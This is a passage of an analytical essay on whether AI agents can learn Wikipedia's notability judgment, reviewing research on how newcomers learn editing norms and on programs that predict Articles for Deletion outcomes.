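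The contrast is striking, but Collins and Thorne had discarded four other replies, including two that gave no explanation. The models are also well over a year old. A more basic problem is that Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass, and would attribute this to written discussion of the puzzle or to developers inserting the answer. Better performance on the same puzzle would therefore not count against their view, and both they and their critics need a new puzzle for each test.

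Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked a set of models to write up an invented discovery of a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none flagged that the detector could not have picked up such a large black hole. On Wikipedia, a similar failure would be to accept a well-formatted article whose claims an expert would find absurd.

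Their latest paper with Newbury and Evans, *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes one weakness as a tendency to answer with or without good grounds. By contrast, an editor who has nothing to add to a deletion discussion can choose not to comment.

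On the other side, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if its internal structure mirrors the rule, so that the same internal state operates in all the cases the rule groups together. Davies had denied that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding and Collins could both be right, because Budding's claim is about what is inside the model and Collins's is about how a community maintains its knowledge. An outsider may still be able to learn a standard that depends on a community for its existence.

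### What deletion discussions leave out

Collins's argument is strongest for research groups that talk in private and publish only the results. At Articles for Deletion (AfD), by contrast, editors conduct nearly all of the debate in public text, mostly with people they know only by username. Collins and Thorne count email and text messages as a continuation of conversation only between people who have already built a relationship face to face. By that standard, many AfD regulars have never had the conversations that supposedly create shared judgment, yet they seem to share a good deal of it.

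A defender of Collins could reply that editors had ordinary upbringings before joining Wikipedia, so they know how local newspapers work and what an advertisement sounds like. Editors also write comments and get answers, unlike an agent that only reads old discussions. Both points are fair, but the second is an argument for letting the agent take part. How much human newcomers gain from such exchanges is also an empirical question.

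The AfD record also preserves more than scientific journals do. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that training on published papers never exposes models to the failed experiments and abandoned ideas. AfD pages keep the losing arguments alongside the winning ones and record the outcome.

The largest omission from the written record is the search for sources. An editor may write "I can't find anything" after two minutes on Google or after an afternoon in a library, and readers can't tell which. Editors rarely list the sources they found and rejected. An agent can run its own search, but years later it may get different results, and it will miss print sources that are not online.

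Only administrators can see a deleted article, so an agent may have the whole deletion discussion without the page it was about. The record also doesn't show who read a discussion and decided not to vote, or why nobody nominated thousands of similar articles for deletion. Some editors also talk by email, in chat channels and at meetups, and outsiders can't tell how often this affects a result.

When Collins returned to the physicists' emails in 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 writers and often couldn't judge how seriously to take a remark. An agent could learn part of an editor's reputation from their past votes and comments, which are public, but it would miss whatever the regulars have learned about one another elsewhere.

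### Predicting, justifying and having standing

"Having the community's judgment" can mean three different things, and the argument about membership affects them differently.

Predicting what members will decide doesn't require membership, or even a view about notability. For example, a bookmaker could set decent odds on deletion discussions from the type of subject and the first few votes.

Giving reasons that members accept is harder than predicting the outcome. A program might correctly predict deletion because the article is about a small company, but editors wouldn't accept that as a reason. An agent would have to discover, for example, that the company paid for its only detailed profile, and explain why the remaining coverage is too thin. The gravitational-wave tests measured a similar ability, since the physicists were judging explanations. Collins passed without being a physicist,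 so a person doesn't need to be a full member. Experienced editors could test whether a model can do the same at AfD by judging its explanations of new cases.

Standing means having a say in what counts as correct. If a respected editor argues that the community has been too strict about local newspapers, other editors may take the disagreement as a reason to change their practice. When a prediction program outputs Keep for an article that editors delete, its developers record an error. Better predictions would reduce the number of errors, but the remaining mismatches would still count as errors unless the community chose to treat the program's outputs as reasons to reconsider its practice.

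The conclusion that an outsider "cannot have it" is therefore nearly true by definition if it is about standing in the community, but much less secure if it is about predicting or justifying decisions. Collins could talk like a physicist, but he told Reisz that the physicists had taken up one of his suggestions on only "one extraordinary occasion". Joe Weber had pioneered the search for gravitational waves, but when he published a paper in 1996 claiming new evidence for his earlier detections, Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it. At AfD, newcomers can vote on their first day, before they have learned much about notability, and the closer decides how much weight to give their reasons.

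## How human newcomers learn what Wikipedia accepts

Most people start editing Wikipedia before they know its rules. They learn by watching other editors, doing small tasks, having their work rejected, reading explanations and sometimes asking a mentor. Researchers have studied all of these, but mainly to find out why so many newcomers leave. There is much less evidence on whether the newcomers who stay get better at judging notability.

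### Watching and small tasks

For *Becoming Wikipedian* (2005), Bryant, Forte and Bruckman interviewed nine active editors about how they had started. They drew on Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's theory of legitimate peripheral participation, in which newcomers join a community by doing simple, low-risk but useful work. Apprentice tailors, for example, begin with finishing touches, then learn to sew, and only later cut the cloth.

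The nine editors' memories fit this theory quite well. All nine first edited subjects they already knew, such as a favourite band, and several avoided big changes. One was willing to "fix a comma here and there" but not to rework a whole article. None mentioned reading an article's discussion page or history before their first edit. By the time of the interviews, all nine began each visit by checking their watchlist, which shows recent changes to the pages an editor has chosen to follow (373 pages for one of them), so they were seeing other people's corrections nearly every day.

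Unlike the tailors, they didn't know at first that there was a community to join. They thought of Wikipedia as a collection of articles to which strangers added facts. Some learned the formatting conventions by looking around the site, and others got help from experienced editors. One recalled that "people started sending me messages telling me where I was going wrong".

Bryant and colleagues spoke only to people who had stayed, so they couldn't tell whether those who left had gone through the same steps. The rules their interviewees described were mostly about formatting and manners, and the notability guideline did not yet exist. Formatting is much easier to learn by watching than notability is, because a newcomer can copy it from any good article. An article's survival is poor evidence that its subject is notable, since the article may have survived only because nobody checked.

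Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009) found that people who became heavy contributors already differed from other newcomers in their first days. This finding makes it less likely that gradual participation turns ordinary newcomers into committed editors. Bryant and colleagues' nine interviewees may have been unusual from the start.

Both findings could be right, because a keen newcomer still has a lot to learn. Someone may make fifty edits in their first week without knowing that companies pay for some magazine profiles. But Panciera and colleagues' result is a problem for any study that compares newcomers who sought help with those who didn't, because the keenest people are probably the most likely both to ask for help and to stay. Experiments that offer help at random avoid this problem.

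### Rejection

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had become less welcoming. They randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who could not see the dates used each newcomer's first session of edits to place them in one of four categories, from vandals to valuable contributors.

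The raters often disagreed about the exact category but nearly always agreed on whether a newcomer was at least trying to help. Halfaker and colleagues called those who were trying to help desirable newcomers. Their share fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady, so a drop in newcomer quality can't easily explain a decline that began in 2007.

Other editors began treating desirable newcomers differently around the time fewer of them stayed. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of desirable newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session, and a year later 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

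Halfaker and colleagues also used a regression to compare 1,708 desirable newcomers. The odds of staying were about 40% lower for those who had an edit reverted in their first session, and about 55% lower for those who worked on a page that editors later deleted. This is good evidence that rejection drives people away, but it isn't conclusive, because the desirable group included people who meant well but contributed nothing useful. They may have been more likely both to be reverted and to lose interest. Retention also fell over the years for reasons that the regression did not explain.

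The raters had the impression that most of these rejections came from misunderstandings of the community's norms. A revert should therefore have been a chance to learn, but by itself it shows only that somebody objected to the edit. A newcomer whose paragraph about a local company is reverted can't tell whether the problem was the source, the tone or the company itself.

Newcomers can ask why their edits were reverted, but they often get no reply. A well-known Wikipedia essay recommends that editors make changes boldly, revert changes they disagree with, and then discuss them. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often experienced editors replied when a newcomer they had reverted wrote on the article's talk page. Editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from 67% in 2005. Editors who used Huggle, a program for judging and rejecting edits as fast as possible, replied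 only 7% of the time. Newcomers also tried 2,250 times to start a discussion after an automated program had reverted them, but none of the major programs could reply.

Twinkle, a tool that adds shortcuts to the ordinary Wikipedia page, also makes reverting quicker, but its users replied 53% of the time, so speed isn't the whole explanation. Huggle shows its users a queue of suspicious edits, so they may never return to an article after reverting an edit there.

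Deletion is a harsher rejection than a revert, and many newcomers face it early. Schneider and colleagues report that about a third of new editors begin by creating an article. They also quote a 2011 issue of The Signpost, according to which only 0.6% of people whose articles were deleted went on editing, compared with 4.4% of those whose articles remained. Some of the difference must come from people who only wanted to advertise something and had no reason to return. Even so, very few people whose articles were deleted stayed long enough to use what they had learned about the threshold for inclusion.

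### Explanations

An explanation can tell a newcomer why an edit was reverted. But by mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message through an automated tool, usually as a prewritten warning. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the wording of these warnings and tracked what the recipients did next. The best wording depended on why people had joined Wikipedia.

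Personalised welcomes seem to be better than generic ones at encouraging newcomers to keep contributing, according to earlier work by Choi and others that Halfaker and colleagues cite. In Halfaker and colleagues' own regression, desirable newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying. That figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because they counted any message from the first two months, and people who kept editing had more time to receive one.

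*Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers’ Response to Feedback in Online Communities* (Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues, 2018) reports one field study and two randomised experiments in which people edited Wikipedia articles. Newcomers who joined as part of a group responded to feedback differently from those who joined alone.

Even a polite explanation may fail if the newcomer doesn't know what its words mean. Schneider and colleagues give the example of "no reliable sources". To an experienced editor, the phrase stands for a policy and an argument about whether a source suits a particular purpose. A newcomer who has cited a company's own website may reasonably think that the site is reliable because nobody knows more about the company.

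Reviewing a draft before publication should teach this more gently, because the author can fix the problem before anyone proposes deletion. Schneider and colleagues recommend the Article Wizard, a step-by-step form that warns authors about common grounds for deletion and introduces the rules gradually. But they found the same difficulty with vocabulary when editors explained why they had not accepted a draft, and authors who don't understand the explanation can't use it to fix the problem.

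### The Teahouse

The Teahouse is a forum where experienced editors give new ones quick, friendly answers. It opened in February 2012, and a bot invites promising newcomers soon after they register. Early studies compared people who accepted the invitation with people who ignored it. Those who accepted may already have been keener, so the studies couldn't show how much the Teahouse itself helped.

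Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes an experiment designed to fix this. Between October 2014 and January 2015, researchers identified 14,766 people who had registered within the previous two days, made at least five edits and received no serious warning. The program invited 11,674 of them, and the other 3,092 formed a randomly chosen control group. The researchers compared everyone invited with the control group, whether or not they visited the Teahouse.

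In the preliminary results, invited newcomers were over 10% more likely than the control group to have edited again after three to four weeks, and over 10% more likely to have made at least five edits between two and six months later. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.031), and several other comparisons showed differences in the same direction that were not significant. The researchers then collected a second round of data. Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, reported higher retention in the short and long term, and among both more and less active newcomers.

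Very few invited newcomers respond to the invitation. Capt_Swing put the response rate at about 2.5% in *HostBot-AI study coordination with NotConfusing*, a planning page for a later trial. If 10 of every 100 newcomers would stay without an invitation and 11 would stay with one, only two or three of the 100 invited would have posted at the Teahouse. For posting to explain the whole increase, one of those two or three would have to have stayed because of it, which would be a very large effect. More likely, some people read the answers without posting, or a friendly message soon after registering was enough to encourage them.

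In the later trial, a machine learning model chose whom to invite. One commenter on the planning page asked whether it might be picking people who would have stayed without an invitation. To find out, the organisers would have to leave some of the model's choices uninvited. One organiser hoped to use 4,281 people who had not been invited because of the daily limit on invitations.

### Tutorials, suggested tasks and mentors

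The Wikipedia Adventure is an interactive tutorial that teaches the basics of editing through a game. Its designers surveyed users, who liked it very much, and then ran a large field experiment in which they invited some newcomers to play. *The Wikipedia Adventure* (2017) reports that neither the invitation nor the tutorial affected how much newcomers contributed over 180 days.

This result is a reason not to judge a lesson by whether people enjoy it. The players may still have learned something, because a person can understand a rule better without editing more. But if newcomers struggled mainly because nobody had clearly explained the basics, a popular tutorial should have made some difference.

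The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, tried a different approach with the Newcomer Homepage. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* that they based it partly on Lave and Wenger's theory. The page suggests articles that need work, on topics the newcomer has chosen. Easy tasks include copy-editing and adding links, medium ones include adding references, and hard ones include expanding short articles. Each newcomer also gets a mentor, an experienced volunteer who answers questions on their own talk page.

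In a controlled experiment on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English, Warncke-Wang and colleagues found modest gains that varied with the newcomer's circumstances. Bayer (2024), in the Signpost review *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, called the findings mostly null. By either account, the theory that fitted nine successful editors so well produced little gain when designers applied it to newcomers in general, as one would expect if people like those nine were unusual from the start.

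The suggested tasks also give little practice in judging notability. All of them involve existing articles, so the newcomer never has to decide whether a subject deserves one. Adding references comes closest, because it requires some judgment about sources.

More structured teaching may work better. In the Wikipedia Education Program, students first study the norms, then make simple edits and move on to harder ones. Warncke-Wang and colleagues report that Li and others found that these students contributed better work and stayed longer than similar newcomers. But the students were not randomly assigned to the program, and they had a teacher and classmates, unlike someone who arrives alone.

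The evidence on mentoring is mixed. Musicant and colleagues found that conversations in an earlier scheme on the English Wikipedia lacked important parts of good mentoring. According to Halfaker and colleagues, such schemes also failed to reach most newcomers. Warncke-Wang and colleagues tested their homepage as a whole, so their results don't show whether its mentors helped.

### Newcomers in deletion discussions

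Few newcomers take part in Articles for Deletion (AfD) discussions, though these should be the best place to learn about notability, since editors there argue about the threshold in public and then see the result. Geiger and Ford studied about 120,000 discussions from June 2007 to July 2011. Only 26% included a newcomer, and only 8% included more than one. The article's creator, who had the most to learn from the discussion, took part less than 18% of the time.

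Newcomers who do take part argue differently from experts. A companion study of the same 72 discussions that Schneider and colleagues read, summarised by Mayfield and Black, found that novices cited policy ineffectively and experts relied too much on stock phrases. Each habit makes the other worse, because a newcomer who misunderstands a rule gets little help from an expert who replies with a shortcut.

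The debate on Emsworth Cricket Club, for example, drew 15 participants, including three without accounts and two who had just registered. All the novices and none of the experienced editors wanted to keep the article. One novice asked why a small team didn't deserve a page, and there were complaints from novices that Wikipedia had articles on celebrities and a breed of dog. Experienced editors could have answered these fair questions by explaining the requirement for independent coverage, but Schneider and colleagues found little constructive discussion between the two groups. Editors deleted the article, and the new accounts were never used to edit anything else.

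Some novices understand a norm and reject it. In a discussion about the film *Prometheus*, experienced editors applied a rule that a planned film should not have its own article until filming begins. One participant replied, "I don't agree with the guideline." This person might have predicted the community's decisions very well, even though they would have voted the other way.

A third newcomer drew a general rule from a single case. After creating an article on St. Andrew's Episcopal School in Amarillo, Texas, the newcomer proposed several other articles for deletion, asking "if my school does not meet WP standards then why should others??" The proposals were partly a protest, but the logic was reasonable. The newcomer didn't realize that editors expect a nominator to consider each article on its merits. Editors also couldn't follow their usual custom of redirecting an elementary school's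 article to its high school, because this school had no high school. An experienced editor defended the newcomer and improved the article, which was kept after the deletion discussion ended without consensus. The newcomer still called the experience "a real turn off" and doubted they would add more articles.

The discussion of William Vickers, a fiddler, went much better. An editor nominated the article for deletion 80 minutes after its creation. Within hours, the author received specific advice they could act on, which is more guidance than most newcomers get from a revert. Since little was known about Vickers, the author refocused the page on his manuscript. When others asked for more sources, the author added a list of recordings. That discussion also ended without consensus, and the author later created ten more articles.

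Newcomers may also affect the quality of decisions. Lam and others measured quality by how often the community later reversed a decision, and found that reversals were more common when newcomers had taken part. People with fewer than 500 edits were also more likely to argue for keeping articles. Yet groups with a range of experience made better decisions than groups whose members had similar experience. A few newcomers among regulars may therefore be useful, but a large group of them, often recruited to save a particular article, probably isn't.

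### A small group of regulars

In Mayfield and Black's collection of AfD debates, a small group of 1,218 editors made half of all contributions, while 77% of participants made fewer than five. Most participants therefore had very little practice at voting on deletions.

Practice doesn't seem to make regular editors agree about where the threshold for inclusion should be. Taraborelli and Ciampaglia studied 223,000 discussions from 2003 to 2010 and found that individual editors tended to keep their preference for Keep or Delete from one debate to the next. If experience taught everyone the same standard, deletionists and inclusionists should gradually have moved closer together. Long practice more plausibly teaches editors which arguments others will take seriously and which cases are not worth fighting over.

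Newcomers also find it hard to change the standard, so they mostly have to learn norms that earlier editors helped write. Halfaker and colleagues found that the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies and guidelines in 2005, and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 editors were making only 16 proposals a year. Over time, editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing rule pages, especially changes by newer editors.

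### What each channel can teach

The interactions with the clearest effects on newcomers teach them little about notability. A Teahouse invitation makes newcomers more likely to stay but teaches them nothing about sources. Reverts and deletions are associated with newcomers leaving, and they show that something was wrong but not necessarily what. The Wikipedia Adventure contained far more instruction than any of these but had no detectable effect on later contributions.

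This makes sense if the experiments were mostly measuring motivation. Newcomers are volunteers who can leave at any time, so encouragement may matter more to them than a good explanation. An agent doesn't need encouragement to come back, so the retention results are weak evidence of how well it would learn. For an agent, the important difference between the channels is how much each reveals about the reasons for a decision.

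By that measure, finished articles are the weakest source, because they leave out everything editors rejected and don't show which surviving pages anyone has examined. Reverts add examples of failure, and deletion discussions add reasons and outcomes, though often in shorthand that novices can't follow. Replies from experienced editors are potentially the most useful, since they can correct a particular misunderstanding, as they did for the Vickers article's author, but they also take the most volunteer time. An agent could read every past discussion, which no newcomer has time to do, but it would still depend on busy people to answer its questions.

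To measure how much judgment newcomers gain from any of this, researchers could ask them which of a set of unfamiliar subjects deserve articles and why, then repeat the exercise after some months of editing. Experienced editors could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The newcomers' scores could then be compared fairly with those of an agent that took the same test.

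## Predicting the outcome of deletion discussions

Researchers have trained programs to predict Wikipedia deletions since at least 2013, and the best of them match the closer's decision more than nine times in ten. This is limited evidence that software can learn what the community accepts, because most of these programs read the finished discussion, which already contains the opinions of the editors whose judgment they are meant to predict. Predicting the outcome from the article and its sources alone is much harder, and there are far fewer results for it.

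Nearly all the published scores are for models released before 2025, so they are little evidence of what current AI can do. They still matter because their main weaknesses come from the tests and would also affect a stronger model's scores.

### The Mayfield and Black collection

Mayfield and Black extracted 402,440 discussions from the English Wikipedia. For each discussion, the collection contains the nomination, votes, comments, usernames, times and the closer's decision. Their figures on votes and citations exclude 20,669 discussions with no recorded outcome and 12,179 in which nobody voted after the nomination. They published their data and code, and nearly all later work on the task builds on their set-up.

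Closers write their decisions in free text, so researchers have to sort them into categories before a program can predict them. Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, used two categories, Delete (73.0%) and Keep (27.0%). In their finer breakdown, 64.0% of outcomes were Delete, 5.9% were redirects to another article and 3.1% were merges. These add up to 73.0%, so the two-way version evidently counts redirects and merges as Delete and everything else, including "no consensus", as Keep. This simplifies the task, but a program that predicts Delete is scored as correct even when editors moved the text into a larger article.

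### How the forecast works

In the masked setting, Mayfield and Black's program first removes the bolded votes from the discussion. It then uses BERT, a language model they chose not to fine-tune, to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Comments with similar wording and meaning get similar lists.

The program divides each list by the natural logarithm of the comment's length, so that length doesn't distort the result, and averages the lists across the discussion. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each of the 768 averages by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of deletion. It learns the weights from discussions whose outcomes are known.

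Averaging loses the information about who replied to whom, and about whether somebody found a good source before or after the Delete votes came in. The order probably mattered in the discussion of "Missed Call", where a Keep voter added links partway through.

Mayfield and Black used a random 5% of the collection, about 20,000 discussions. They split this sample into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. Using twenty times as much data improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, so this kind of program had already learned most of what it could from the sample.

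Always answering Delete would have been right 74.0% of the time in the tests. A simple program that only checked which words appeared in the discussion was right 84.2% of the time, and one that used BERT was right 85.8% of the time.

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

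Here p_o is the share of cases in which the program and the closer agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each chooses each outcome. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that always answers Delete agrees with closers in 74.0% of cases but has a kappa of 0, because chance would produce the same agreement. If a program predicts Delete about as often as closers choose it, chance agreement is 0.74² + 0.26², or roughly 0.615. An accuracy of 85.8% then gives a kappa of about 0.63, close to the 0.62 that Mayfield and Black reported. The simple word-based program reached a kappa of 0.58.

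### A program that only counts votes

When Mayfield and Black gave the program the number and percentage of votes for each outcome, its accuracy rose to 93.5% and its kappa to 0.83. They found no significant difference in accuracy between a program given only the votes and one also given the text of the comments.

Their other figures make it possible to work out how well a much cruder program would do. Suppose it counts the bolded votes, predicts whichever side has more, and predicts Delete when they are equal. Closers followed the majority in 94.8% of untied discussions and chose Delete in 66.9% of ties, which made up 7.6% of the total. The expected accuracy is therefore:

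0.924 × 0.948 + 0.076 × 0.669 ≈ 0.927

Counting votes without reading the arguments would therefore predict the outcome correctly about 92.7% of the time. The trained program would be about 0.8 percentage points more accurate, and even that gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different samples. Vote counting would also be about seven points more accurate than the program that was given all the arguments without the votes.

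Closers follow large majorities even more reliably. Mayfield and Black found that closers almost never overruled a Delete majority of at least two votes or a Keep majority of at least four. The nominator's opinion, which isn't counted as a vote, may explain part of the difference between the two thresholds. Discussions averaged only 4.3 votes in the last ten years of the data, so a few people can settle a result.

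This weakens these scores as evidence of judgment. A program that sees the votes could score high because it has learned what makes a topic notable, but it could equally do so by counting votes. The baseline should therefore be 92.7%, not 74.0%, and a program could beat even that by learning when closers ignore votes from new accounts, without learning anything about sources.

Removing the bolded words only partly hides editors' votes, because the sentence that follows usually makes their preference obvious. "Just a junk article, not notable" is plainly a vote for deletion. Mayfield and Black tested this by having a program predict individual votes from the reasons given for them. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for always choosing the more common vote. Many of its errors were on comments that gave little information, such as "Per all the above", or in which the voter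 was unsure. The 85.8% score on masked discussions therefore probably comes more from inferring and counting votes, with some errors, than from assessing the arguments.

The results for short and long discussions fit this explanation. In discussions with five or fewer contributions, the masked program correctly predicted 92.9% of deletions but only 71.9% of Keep outcomes. The version with votes correctly predicted 91.8% of those Keep outcomes. A short discussion that ends in Keep often contains a long complaint from the nominator and a few brief replies, so the average of the text may look like a case for deletion. Both versions did worse overall in discussions with more than ten contributions. The masked program was right about 75% of the time and the version with votes about 85%, whichever way the discussion ended. Both versions were generally least accurate on the cases that editors found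 hardest to settle.

### Forecasts during a discussion

Predicting the result before everyone has voted is harder. Mayfield and Black reran their forecast after every contribution, using only what editors had written so far. Accuracy was 79.7% with the votes (κ = 0.55) and 73.4% without them (κ = 0.41).

The drop from 93.5% to 79.7% partly comes from a change in the test. Each contribution to a discussion now supplies a test case, so long and contentious debates count for much more. These debates end in Keep more often, which lowers the score for always answering Delete from 74.0% to 62.1%. The program with votes beat that baseline by 17.6 points on partial discussions and 19.5 on complete ones. The 79.7% is also an average over all stages of a discussion. Accuracy was lower near the start and improved steadily as people contributed.

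Mayfield and Black were more interested in how the forecast changed during a discussion than in the forecast itself. They defined a contribution's impact as half the total change in the predicted probabilities of the possible outcomes, so a vote that moves Delete from 60% to 75% and Keep from 40% to 25% has an impact of 0.15. A discussion's volatility is the sum of these impacts. The most volatile discussion in the collection, about "Justin Bieber on Twitter", had nearly 100 votes, a rewrite of the article and an appeal to deletion review. In other long debates, late votes that merely agreed with the nominator moved the forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

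Mayfield and Black caution that a contribution to a discussion can shift the forecast without influencing anyone. An early Keep vote may persuade later voters, or it may simply reflect that the subject is notable. Their program doesn't take the article as input, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A confident forecast of a discussion's outcome may reveal little about notability, as one of Mayfield and Black's examples shows. In a debate over a Canadian magician, only the first vote moved the forecast by more than 0.05, and the probability of deletion was well over 99% by the time later voters arrived. Editors deleted the article, as forecast, but somebody later recreated it with more content, and it was on Wikipedia when Mayfield and Black wrote their paper.

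Mayfield and Black also suggested that software could recommend a pause when an administrator is about to make a "surprising" decision. The vote-counter calculation is a reason for caution, because if a program relies mostly on votes, the decisions it flags as surprising will mainly be those that go against the majority. Some of these will be mistakes, but in others the closer will have followed the deletion policy by giving more weight to the better argument.

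### Eight outcomes instead of two

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *WiDe-analysis*, tried a more detailed version of the task on newer data, with programs choosing among eight outcomes. They collected 18,528 discussions from January 2023 to July 2024 and kept 3,709 for testing. The outcome was Delete in 2,010 test cases, so always answering Delete would be right about 54% of the time.

With outcomes this unequal, accuracy mostly measures performance on the common ones. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke therefore also calculated F1 for each outcome and reported the average, which gives a rare outcome as much weight as Delete. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of a program's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual cases of that outcome that the program finds.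 Always answering Delete gives an average F1 of only about 0.09.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's best model was RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned on about 13,000 discussions. With the votes visible, its accuracy was 79% and its average F1 was 0.58. With the votes masked, these fell to 73% and 0.52. They had expected a larger drop and concluded that the votes can be inferred from the comments, which the earlier results also suggest.

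| Outcome | Share of test cases | F1, votes visible | F1, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 54.2% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Keep | 16.3% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Redirect | 12.7% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| No consensus | 6.4% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Merge | 5.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Speedy keep | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Speedy delete | 1.3% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Withdrawn | 1.0% | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The program was very good at recognising deletions and poor at recognising "no consensus". A closer who chooses that outcome has decided that neither side's case was strong enough, and an agent would need the same kind of judgment in hard cases. Errors that confuse "no consensus" with "keep" do little harm, since the article stays either way. Length may also explain some of the errors. Discussions without consensus tend to be the longest, and models of this family usually read only about 512 words or word fragments at a time, so the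 program may have missed the end of many of them.

Several of the other low scores have more to do with procedure than with notability. "Withdrawn" means that the nominator retracted the nomination, and the two speedy outcomes mean that the case met special criteria for skipping the usual week. In the masked setting, the program often confused speedy deletion with ordinary deletion because editors discuss the two in much the same way. The test also included only 36 withdrawn nominations, so a few different predictions would change that score noticeably.

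Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time. They gave it the title, the discussion with its votes and a one-line description of each possible outcome. It predicted the outcome correctly 76% of the time without examples and 77% with a few examples in the prompt, but its average F1 scores were only 0.40 and 0.45, respectively. It nearly matched the fine-tuned model on common outcomes but fell well behind on rare ones, as one would expect of a capable model that has seen only a few examples of how closers use labels such as "speedy keep".

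Llama 3, a much smaller model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, reached 75% accuracy on the same task. Both models could probably get most cases right just by reading the votes, since Llama 3 is unlikely to have understood notability almost as well as GPT-4o did. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke did not compare the models with a simple vote count, so there is no way to know how much of the 79% required more than reading the votes.

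The researchers asked GPT-4o for a three-sentence explanation with each answer, but they did not score the explanations. Their software can also explain its predictions. In their example, it predicts speedy deletion and adds that the references are unreliable and the article is badly written. An editor could say the same of many articles at AfD. The software also could not check the references, because its only input was the discussion.

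### From one wiki to another

A program that had learned what Wikipedia's editors mean by notability should be of limited use on a site with a different purpose. In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) trained programs on deletion discussions from one site and tested them on another. They reduced the outcomes to Keep and Delete and left the votes visible to the programs.

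On a test of English Wikipedia discussions, a program trained on English Wikipedia scored an F1 of 0.76, and one trained on discussions about Wikidata properties scored 0.67. Wikidata is a database of facts, and its properties are types of fact, such as a person's date of birth. The second program was trained on only 349 discussions, in which editors debated whether the database needed another property rather than, for example, newspaper coverage of a company. It most likely carried over the language of agreement and objection, including the words "keep" and "delete" themselves.

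Transfer from Wikipedia to other projects was worse than the reverse. The program trained on Wikipedia scored 0.61 on Wikidata properties. It scored 0.43 on Wikidata's entries for individual things, compared with 0.89 for a program trained on those entries. On Wikinews, the Wikipedia program scored higher (0.44) than the one trained on Wikinews itself (0.35), but neither score is very reliable because there were only 63 Wikinews discussions for training and 19 for testing.

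The strangest results are for Wikiquote, a collection of quotations. Programs trained on the other sites scored between 0.01 and 0.07 there, while one trained on Wikiquote scored 0.94. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute this to Wikiquote's distinctive discussions and small number of editors. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because with only two possible answers, even a coin toss would normally score much higher than 0.07. A mismatch in the labels, or a score that covers only the rarer outcome, would explain such numbers more easily than a difference in culture.

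Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also tried SetFit, a method designed for small amounts of data. It compares labelled examples in pairs and adjusts their embeddings so that discussions with the same outcome end up close together. From 100 examples it can make 4,950 pairs. On English Wikipedia, SetFit scored 0.65 with only 100 training discussions, while RoBERTa-Large scored about 0.6 with nearly 13,000. This may not show that a program new to Wikipedia can learn quickly, because a representative sample of 100 would contain about one withdrawn nomination and one speedy deletion, and it is hard to see how SetFit could learn eight outcomes from that. The researchers left repeated runs with different samples for later work.

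With votes masked, the best of the larger fine-tuned models scored 0.85 on Spanish Wikipedia but only 0.49 on Greek. There were eight times as many Spanish discussions as Greek ones, and Spanish editors seem to state their views more explicitly. Each model was trained and tested in one language, so these results don't show whether a standard learned on one Wikipedia carries over to another.

### Prediction without the discussion

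In 2013, Gelley and Suel's *Automated Decision Support for Human Tasks in a Collaborative System* came closer to testing whether software can judge an article. Their program used up to 41 measurements of an article and its history, but no deletion discussions. The measurements included the number of references, the number of search results for the title, the proportion of verbs and the number of edits the article's creator had made. The program combined them with a random forest, a method that takes the most common answer from many simple decision trees.

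For AfD, Gelley and Suel collected 1,068 articles nominated in early 2013, 270 of which editors had deleted. When the program predicted deletion, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 33% of the deleted articles. That means it flagged about 93 articles, about 4 of them wrongly, and missed about 180 that were deleted. This works out at roughly 83% accuracy overall, against 75% for predicting that every article would survive. Gelley and Suel favoured precision because they thought it worse to flag a good article than to miss a bad one.

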